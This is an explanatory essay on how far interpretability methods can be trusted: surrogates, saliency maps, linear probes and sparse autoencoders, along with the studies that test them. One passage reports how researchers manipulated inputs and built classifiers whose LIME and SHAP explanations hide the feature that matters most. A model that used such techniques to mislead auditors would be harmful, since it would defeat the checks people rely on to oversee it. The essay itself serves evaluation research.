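In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez makes a related comparison between toy models and the short rule lists and small decision trees that imitate a network over its whole range of inputs. Toy models, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, are so simple that nobody expects them to approximate their targets. Páez excludes LIME from the comparison because he considers it too unstable. He also notes that a toy model and a full-scale model in physics are both about the same phenomenon, whereas a surrogate is about another model.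 He doubts that a rule list could be similar or isomorphic to a network, and follows the accounts on which users make something a representation. On his view, people understand a network through a surrogate to the extent that they can use the surrogate to draw inferences about the network and act on them.

### Sullivan's test

If falsehood alone is no objection, we need a way to tell useful distortions from misleading ones. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) compares the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the Dutch modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption shifted blame from motorways to farms, and they later removed it. The gas law is also false, but the interactions it leaves out have almost no effect on the result at low pressure and high temperature. On Michael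 Strevens's account of minimalist idealization, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome.

Sullivan's framework asks what purpose an explanation serves, what kind of idealization it uses and why that kind is legitimate, whether it passes a test suited to that kind, and whether the people who receive it understand its limits. On the assumption that LIME and SHAP aim at minimalist idealization, she proposes three possible tests. Here *b* is the network, *e* the surrogate and *X* the full set of input features:

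- Map: *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*.
- Elimination: *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every set *Y* of features that the surrogate marks as irrelevant.
- Probability: one of these rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*.

For the wolf classifier, elimination would require that the network still outputs "wolf" after someone removes the animal from the photograph and leaves the snow. The map rule would require the surrogate to match the network on all photographs. Sullivan points out that even a perfect match would not show that the surrogate and the network rely on the same features, which is usually what people want to know.

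Sullivan finds a considerable risk of what she calls idealization failure in both methods. In one comparison of feature-importance methods, the best performer agreed with the network in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested elimination, and she took successful attempts to manipulate LIME and SHAP as a sign that they would not pass such a test reliably. The low agreement is weak evidence against LIME, because Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed that its explanations match the network across all inputs. The lack of elimination tests is a bigger problem, since elimination concerns the single case that LIME is supposed to explain, but it does not show that LIME would fail them.

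As a remedy, Sullivan also suggests that auditors could use LIME, SHAP and other methods together and rely on the findings they share. Chemists similarly use two theories of bonding with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses. But auditors would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and a loan applicant who received several might only be confused.

### Scrambling the weights

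Saliency maps often look convincing because they trace the object in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They computed maps for a set of images using a trained image classifier, then replaced its learned weights with random ones, one block at a time from the output layer down, until none of the learned weights remained. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. A map that depends on the learned weights should change substantially.

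Plain gradient maps changed when the weights changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however the weights changed, as did its combination with GradCAM.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In their maps for an image of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after many of the network's blocks had random weights. The old and new maps were still similar when the comparison ignored the signs of their values, but with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. A person looking at brightness alone would have missed this drop.

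In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training set and did no better than chance on new images. Gradient maps again changed, but the Guided Backprop map of a handwritten zero still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

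The formulas explain part of this. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of the image can appear in the map. In images of white digits on black, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero regardless of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Weili Nie and colleagues, which found that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants.

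Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier and finds that the maps change a great deal when the weights are random. Researchers who train probes on activations use a similar control. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement and doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map that varied with the weights in some arbitrary way would also pass.

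### What an unchanged map is about

If the map of the junco is the same for the trained network and its scrambled copy, the map might represent the network badly, or it might represent something else.

If users determine what a saliency map represents, the map represents the network, though probably badly. An analyst who takes the bright outline to mark the pixels the network relied on is imputing that reliance to the network, as DEKI requires, but the procedure gives no reason to think the network relied on those pixels. The map is then like the shipbuilder's barrel. On the stricter account of Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, the scrambling result defeats the inference from the outline to the network, so the map doesn't represent the network's reliance on anything.

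The analyst could still be right by luck, since the trained network may use the bird's outline. But the method produces the same map for the scrambled network, which cannot recognise birds. The map therefore can't be evidence about any difference between the two networks, including anything the trained one has learned.

The obvious alternative is that the map represents the image. If bright areas are read as edges, the map shows fairly accurately where the edges in the photograph are. The map might also represent the network's architecture, which stays the same when the weights are scrambled. Like the ant's trail, however, the map represents what it resembles only if somebody uses it that way, and people who want to find edges have simpler tools. An analyst who learns of the scrambling result can read the map as a picture of edges or discard it, but can no longer justify reading it as a record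 of what the network learned.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn this into a general requirement. A method should give similar explanations for similar models and distinct explanations for distinct ones, and likewise for individual predictions. They say the scrambling results show that most saliency maps violate this requirement, which is a stronger claim than Adebayo and colleagues' findings support, since plain gradients and GradCAM passed. They also cite a case from Rudin in which two radically different predictions have similar maps. Their requirement allows for exceptions, because the same explanation may sometimes be correct for two different networks. They also want different methods to agree, but only after each has met the requirement by itself, since several methods can agree on a wrong answer.

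### Manipulated maps

Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) changed the input instead of the weights. They altered images too slightly for people to notice, and the network gave the same labels, but the explanations changed drastically. For a plain gradient, this need not be an error. In the example above, the gradient at (3.1, 2.1) is (2.1, 3.1) instead of (2, 3), and in a large network the slope can change far more abruptly. Each map may be correct about the slope at its own image. The experiment refutes the broader reading that a map gives the reason the network labels an image a dog, because that reason should hold for two images that look identical.

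Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that people can exploit LIME and SHAP to hide how a classifier works. They built classifiers whose explanations concealed the feature that mattered most. This works because the altered copies that these methods generate differ from real data, so a classifier can treat the two differently. LIME may then correctly describe how the classifier behaves on the copies, but the user wants to know how it behaves on real applicants.

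In a third result, reported by Páez, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues (2019) found that adding a constant to the input data led numerous methods to incorrect attributions, although the network performed exactly as before. The two-input model shows how this can happen. Suppose we add 10 to both inputs and the model subtracts it before multiplying. The inputs (3, 2) become (13, 12), and every output stays the same. The gradient is still (2, 3), but gradient times input changes from (6, 6) to (26, 36). Gradient times input therefore depends on where the input scale starts as well as on how the model behaves.

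### A limit on attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers common tasks such as describing local behaviour, finding features that a model wrongly relies on, and advising people how to change a decision.

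A one-input example illustrates the problem, though it is not their proof. Suppose one model computes *x* and another computes *x*(4 − *x*). Both output 0 at *x* = 0 and 3 at *x* = 3, so with a baseline of 0, completeness requires the input's attribution at 3 to be 3 in both models. Yet a small increase in *x* from 3 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A user who takes the positive attribution to mean that increasing *x* raises the output would be wrong about the second model.

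Running both models at 3.1 answers the question, since they return 3.1 and 2.79. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about a model, then evaluating it repeatedly to find out. The theorem shows that people cannot safely read the quantities defined by integrated gradients and SHAP as answers to other questions about behaviour. It does not imply that these methods compute those quantities incorrectly, and it does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete (in the example at (3, 2), they add up to 5, not 6).

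### The network or the world

Many scientists use these methods to learn about diseases or molecules and have little interest in the network. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanation methods can be used to study either the network or the world. LIME helps to explain a classifier's decisions when applied to well-understood test cases, but it may point to patterns produced by some mechanism in the world when applied to data that nobody understands yet. They insist that researchers then make the explanations testable, like any other scientific explanation.

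A surrogate can be accurate about a network without being equally accurate about the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs over the whole dataset. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. But it accounted for only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate missed whatever made the network better than a linear model. Someone who wanted to understand insurance costs would have done better to use the linear model trained on the data than the surrogate.

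Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, nonetheless thinks approximate explanations can produce scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and test the hypotheses drawn from them. His example is a study of pancreas tissue by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes and used attribution methods to see what the networks responded to. The best network relied more on nerve structures and two other cell types than on the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually associate with the disease. The attribution maps also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After controlling for age, sex and body mass index, they found that this distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes.

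Oh admits that he relies on a single case and gives no measure of how approximate an explanation may be. In the case he uses, though, the evidence about diabetes came from the measured distances, and the map was only a guide to where to look. The finding would therefore hold even if the map had been wrong about the network.

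## Linear probes

LIME and saliency maps relate a network's output to its input and leave out the layers in between. Researchers use linear probes to study those layers. They train a probe to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from the network's activations alone. If the probe predicts tense well, they often conclude that the network represents it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model separates nouns from verbs. She runs a few thousand sentences through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and records each word's activation *h* at that layer. Using words that people have labelled, she fits a linear probe, which consists of a vector *w* and a number *b*, so that *w·h* + *b* is positive for nouns and negative for verbs as often as possible. She then counts how often the probe is right on sentences she didn't use to fit it.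 For a property with more than two values, the probe computes a score for each value and picks the value with the highest score.

Like a feature from a sparse autoencoder, *w* gives a direction in activation space, but here the researcher chooses the concept in advance and supplies the labels. The probe's accuracy is the reading of a measuring instrument. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, it depends on the type of probe and the data used to train it, as well as on the network. For example, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, report 93.5% accuracy for a probe that labels the names of people, places and organisations. But 86.1% of the words in their data carry the same label, so a rule that always gave that label would score 86.1% without using the activations.

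### Sentiment in an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. The researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for patterns that distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. Several components of the activations correlated with sentiment (*p* < 0.05), and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

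The correlations are the easier result to explain. At that significance level, about one test in twenty passes by chance even with no real correlation, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for running many tests. They expect that the correlations would not remain significant after such a correction.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the probe's accuracy, because the probe correctly classified sentences outside its training data. An untrained network still gives different words different activations. "Awful" and "wonderful" enter as different random vectors, and traces of both can survive the random layers and the averaging. The probe then learns from the labels which traces go with bad reviews. If so, its reading is correct, but it combines information from the reviews with a link to sentiment that comes from the labels.

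The researchers therefore propose comparing a trained network with randomized copies of itself instead of with guessing. If *k* out of *B* random copies give a probe at least as good as the trained network's, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). They used 100 copies in each of three experiments:

- Sentiment, with 1,000 sentences: every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies.
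- Parts of speech: only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than against a rule that always gives the commonest tag.
- The latitude and longitude of named places, in a small model called Pythia-160m: the word vectors that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation. The researchers kept these vectors and randomized only the layers above them, and the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did better than that, by about 25 standard deviations.

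In the geography experiment, the word vectors already contained much of the information that might seem to come from the layers. Training produced those vectors too, so the model did learn something about geography, but its layers added only a little that a linear probe could read. Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers and a probe on averaged activations could miss what it does with word order.

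### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe with enough capacity and data can learn almost any labelling, as long as the activations still identify the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this for the language model ELMo. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, and kept that tag the same in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

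| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Even the linear probe learned most of the meaningless tags. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

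Later researchers kept the idea of a control but questioned this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the ideal solution to the control task, which makes the task a poor match for a linguistic one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the mistaken assumption that activations cannot contain the answer to a random task. Activations that identify the word are enough to give the answer once the probe has learned each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information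 needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so a probe that has to memorise a long list of tags scores worse.

Control tasks remain in use, and researchers now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

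*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations "genuinely" encode the property. That is fair if "encode" means that the probe did not merely memorise. But a control task changes the labels but not the network, so it can't show whether training put the information there or whether the network uses it.

### Information a network does not need

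Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe would find a property that was useless to the network. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, they used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs. For one type of network, a probe with one hidden layer identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

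Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for this type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and again about the same whether or not tense was useful.

Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task that did not involve tense. The network received two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and had to determine whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* did not affect the answer, but a probe could detect it from the activations with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy was lower for smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains irrelevant information.

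Neuroscientists also distinguish between information that is available and information that is used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from signals in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

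### Removing what the probe found

Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which tests whether a network uses a property by deleting that property from its activations and observing how its output changes. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

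The repetition is necessary because a network can hold the same information twice. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both equal to +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and later layers use only coordinate 1. A probe could classify every word correctly using only coordinate 2. Deleting coordinate 2 would not change the output, even though the network uses the distinction between nouns and verbs. The output would change only once coordinate 1 was deleted too.

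Deleting any directions may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives some of their results for the final layer. Unaltered, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because BERT could see the word it had to predict in this version of the test.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Words predicted after deletion | After random deletion |
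|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the starts of phrases quite well, but deleting that information didn't hurt BERT's performance. Across six properties, they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage done by deletion. This is weaker evidence than the phrase result, because six properties is a small sample and they deleted far more directions for some properties than for others. The phrase result holds only for one layer and one test. When BERT had to predict hidden words, deleting phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about a point, and deletion at some middle layers did more damage.

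*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and found that the original deletion method removed too much other information. The method needed 779 deletions to remove the grammatical relations between words, though BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. BERT then predicted 8.7% of words correctly, compared with 4.7% after the same number of random deletions. The method therefore gave no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations or fine-grained parts of speech.

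Two newer methods delete only about one direction per class. Removing any of the three properties with these methods lowered accuracy more than random deletion did. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.9% with one method and 90.2% with the other, while random deletion had almost no effect. These results still support the claim that BERT uses parts of speech, but the loss is 4 to 7 points rather than the original 32. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had no data on phrase boundaries. Excessive deletion could not explain the original phrase-boundary result, since it would have lowered BERT's accuracy. BERT might still use phrase boundaries in a form that linear deletion leaves intact.

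### What a probe is about

A probe's proper target is the activations at one layer, for one kind of input. Its key translates 97% accuracy on held-out data into the claim that a linear rule can recover the label from such activations about 97% of the time. Fresh data of the same kind could show that claim to be false. A claim of this kind can be true even of a network that has learned nothing, since the untrained BERT's activations also make some information about sentiment available. It is a mistake to conclude from the probe's accuracy that the network computes sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. In DEKI's terms, the key covers the activations, but the researcher imputes a property to the network's computation.

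The narrower claim is useful because, as Ravichander and colleagues note, people often use a network's activations as input to another task and then need to know what information the activations contain, however it got there. A low probe score doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear rule can't read.

Some philosophers would count the availability of information as representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a tradition on which a state represents something by carrying information about it, as a thermometer carries information about temperature. A successful probe comes close to showing that activations represent a property in this sense, but on a loose version of the view, an untrained BERT would represent sentiment. Harding avoids this result by adding a condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports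 that she requires the activations to carry information about a property and the system to use that information for its task. These two conditions roughly match Freiesleben's coactivation and functional role.

An intervention can support the claim that a model uses a property only if it changes that property and little else. Canby, Davies and colleagues measured both requirements in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), using sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT must choose "locks" or "lock". An intervention should make "boy" plural in the activations (completeness, *C*) without changing the grammatical number of "keys" (selectivity, *S*, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's). They score reliability as 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), so an intervention that does nothing gets zero despite perfect selectivity.

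No method was reliable at every layer, and replacing a property's value worked far better than deleting the property. Canby and colleagues have to measure the change with further probes, so their scores show what information became available after the intervention. The verb BERT then predicts shows whether it used that information. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama 3 8B.

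A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on the language model Minerva-7B separated true from false premises with 0.77 accuracy, but deleting what it had found changed only three outputs, no more than an unrelated control did. The model may not use the information, or the probe may have found a direction like coordinate 2 in the example above. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a test that separates these possibilities by probing Llama 2 7B for people's birth years. Earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answers about birth years, so if a probe's direction doesn't change them, the problem is with the probe.

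Even a successful intervention does not establish what role the information plays in the network. Hu and colleagues compare experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song at once, but permanently damaging the same region disrupts the song only for a time. The sudden loss also disturbs the regions downstream, so its effect does not show what the silenced region contributes. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform and predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. For Canby's sentence, a researcher who thinks that BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb should predict that changing the number of "boy" will switch "locks" to "lock", and that changing only the number of "keys" will not.

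## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A researcher who trains a linear probe has to choose the concept and supply labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders, the method used to find the coffee feature, need neither, so researchers can use them to find concepts they hadn't thought to look for. But since nobody specified what the result should be, it is harder to tell whether a feature belongs to the network or only to the dictionary of directions that the autoencoder learned.

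### Superposition

Most single neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

For example, three concepts can share a plane if their unit vectors *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ point 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, the activation is *v*₁. Its dot product with *v*₁ is 1, and its dot products with the other two vectors are −0.5. A network that sets negative values to zero, as many do, then correctly identifies the first concept as the only one present. If the first two concepts are both present, their dot products with the activation fall to 0.5 each. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when no concept is present. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at a time, which is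 plausible for text, since a sentence involves very few of the concepts one could write about.

### Training and labelling

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition. It has two parts, with a wide layer between them. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of values *z*, one per unit, and the decoder tries to rebuild *h* from them:

- *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero;
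- *ĥ* = *W*𝒹*z* + *b*𝒹, where each column of *W*𝒹 is the direction that belongs to one unit.

The columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the loss ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λΣ*z*ᵢ. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the values. A larger λ leaves fewer units active. Designers usually fix the length of every dictionary vector at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the values. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values. Neither version's loss measures whether a unit stands for a concept or whether the network's later layers use it.

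Researchers label features after training the autoencoder. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes the basic procedure, in which researchers show a language model some texts on which a feature has a high value and some on which it has a low value, then ask what the first group has in common. The answers range from "Hollywood or the film industry" to "A person named Katie or Kathryn". To score a label, researchers have a language model mark which texts fit it and compare the marks with the feature's values. A high score means the label predicts when the feature is active. Researchers disagree about which texts to use, because a vague label can separate a feature's strongest examples from random text, while a very narrow one may miss texts on which the feature is moderately active.

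### The red square

Suppose a network uses the direction (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "square", so that a red square produces the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with these two vectors reconstructs the activation exactly, with values of 1 and 1 and a penalty of 2 (taking λ as 1). A dictionary with a single unit vector along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), also reconstructs it exactly, with one value of about 1.41 and therefore a penalty of about 1.41. If red and square always occur together in the training data, the lower penalty favours the single vector. The labelling model would then name that vector "red square", although the network has separate directions for "red" and "square".

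If red and square also occur apart, the diagonal is not enough, but a dictionary with room for a third vector can include it as well:

| Dictionary | Penalty for red alone | Penalty for square alone | Penalty for a red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Diagonal only | No exact reconstruction | No exact reconstruction | 1.41 |
| Red, square and diagonal | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Training rewards a large autoencoder for learning combinations of features, even when the parts often occur separately. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, raises this problem in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six directions are enough to describe them, but a large autoencoder might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. Smith compares this to a Borges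 character who gives every number its own name and so has no number system. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have one unit for every piece of data.

The "red square" feature describes the activations correctly, since it reconstructs them. But if a later layer uses the colour and ignores the shape, the network does not treat red squares as one thing. When colour and shape always occur together, a researcher can find this out only by changing the first coordinate alone and measuring the effect downstream.

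In the last row of the table, the diagonal vector accounts for red squares, so the "red" unit is inactive on them. The unit's label is therefore accurate for the examples that activate it, but false if read as a claim that the unit is active on everything red. Researchers call this feature absorption. In a language model, a "math" feature may stay inactive on texts about algebra because an "algebra" feature accounts for them.

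Looking at the texts that activate a feature can't reveal the texts it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such misses in an autoencoder with a million units, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 passages that activated it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored highly, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of held-back real examples, so badly written passages don't explain most of the failures.

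Only about 6% of the well-labelled features were this unreliable, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four fifths of their sample because those features were too rare to test or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell across seven types of autoencoder as dictionaries grew. Absorption could explain part of this decline, since a larger dictionary has a greater number of specific features that can activate in place of general ones.

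### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested this by comparing small and large dictionaries for the same activations. Some features from the large dictionary improved the small one when added, so the small dictionary was incomplete. Others could replace features the small dictionary already had.

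The features of the large dictionary were not basic units either. Leask trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first and found that many features were combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, as "red square" combines "red" and "square". Leask concludes that researchers should look for basic units by other means or choose whatever dictionary size suits their task.

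Using dictionaries of several sizes is defensible, because a street plan and a road atlas also show different things and both may be accurate. But this defence does not support claims about how many concepts a network has, or about whether it has a separate feature for red squares, because the answers change with the dictionary size that the researcher chose.

### Retraining with a different random start

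Dictionaries of the same size also vary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. Each had 16,384 units and received the same activations in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. For each feature in one dictionary, the researchers looked for a similar vector in the other 95. They counted two vectors as a match if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at least 0.7.

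About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The matching rule is lenient enough that "red" and the "red square" diagonal in the example above, which have a cosine of 0.71, would count as the same feature. With a stricter threshold, fewer features are stable.

Unstable features tended to be active less often and to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4%, compared with 32% for stable features. Unstable features also had less effect on GPT-2's predictions when Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into the model. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even when the researchers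 removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they are active.

Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Changing the autoencoder's design had a larger effect. In a version with the sparsity penalty described above, 81% of features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but this version captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Whether a feature reappears therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as on GPT-2.

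The unstable features are not simply noise. A subspace is the set of points reachable by combining certain directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main subspace that one run's unstable features occupy, and it fitted the unstable features of other runs nearly as well. This suggests that the autoencoders find the same subspace but divide it into features differently.

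One experiment tested how this could happen using artificial activations, each the sum of eight vectors from a known set of 100 in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the vectors were spread freely, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in almost every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two vectors in a plane that don't lie along the same line can be combined to reach every point in it, so many different sets of directions reconstruct the same data.

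Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this shows a possible cause of unstable features but doesn't establish that it causes all of them. The region in GPT-2 is also far larger than a plane. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, and the stable ones over about 80%. A region that large is reproducible but too broad to represent any one concept.

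### Autoencoders on random networks

The randomized control that revealed a problem with the sentiment probe on BERT can also be used to test autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes, some with learned weights and some with random ones. In many settings, the feature labels and reconstructions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

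As with BERT, the explanation may be that a feature can track the traces of one word and so receive an accurate label. A good label score shows that the label fits the feature, but not that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running random controls and measuring how abstract features are. Tracking a word is easy even in a random network, but tracking an idea that people express in many ways should be much harder.

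When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the labels could still score highly. This is good evidence that many of the stable features in the trained GPT-2 depend on what it learned.

The features' stability across runs is weaker evidence that GPT-2 itself uses them as units, because all 96 autoencoders had the same design and would share its biases. If red and square always occurred together, every run with a sparsity penalty could learn a single "red square" feature, which would be perfectly stable even if GPT-2 used the two separately. Retraining one type of autoencoder is like looking again through copies of the same microscope, whereas Hacking's biologists could compare different kinds of microscope.

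### Known and unknown concepts

If a dictionary contained the network's own concepts, its features should be good at detecting them. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), as reported by Peng and colleagues, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They compared simple probes trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes trained on autoencoder features. The probes trained on features did no better, even when there were few examples or some of the labels were wrong. In a separate study by Wu and colleagues, with 500 concepts, an ordinary probe and asking a language model directly both worked better than the autoencoder. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give autoencoders lower priority.

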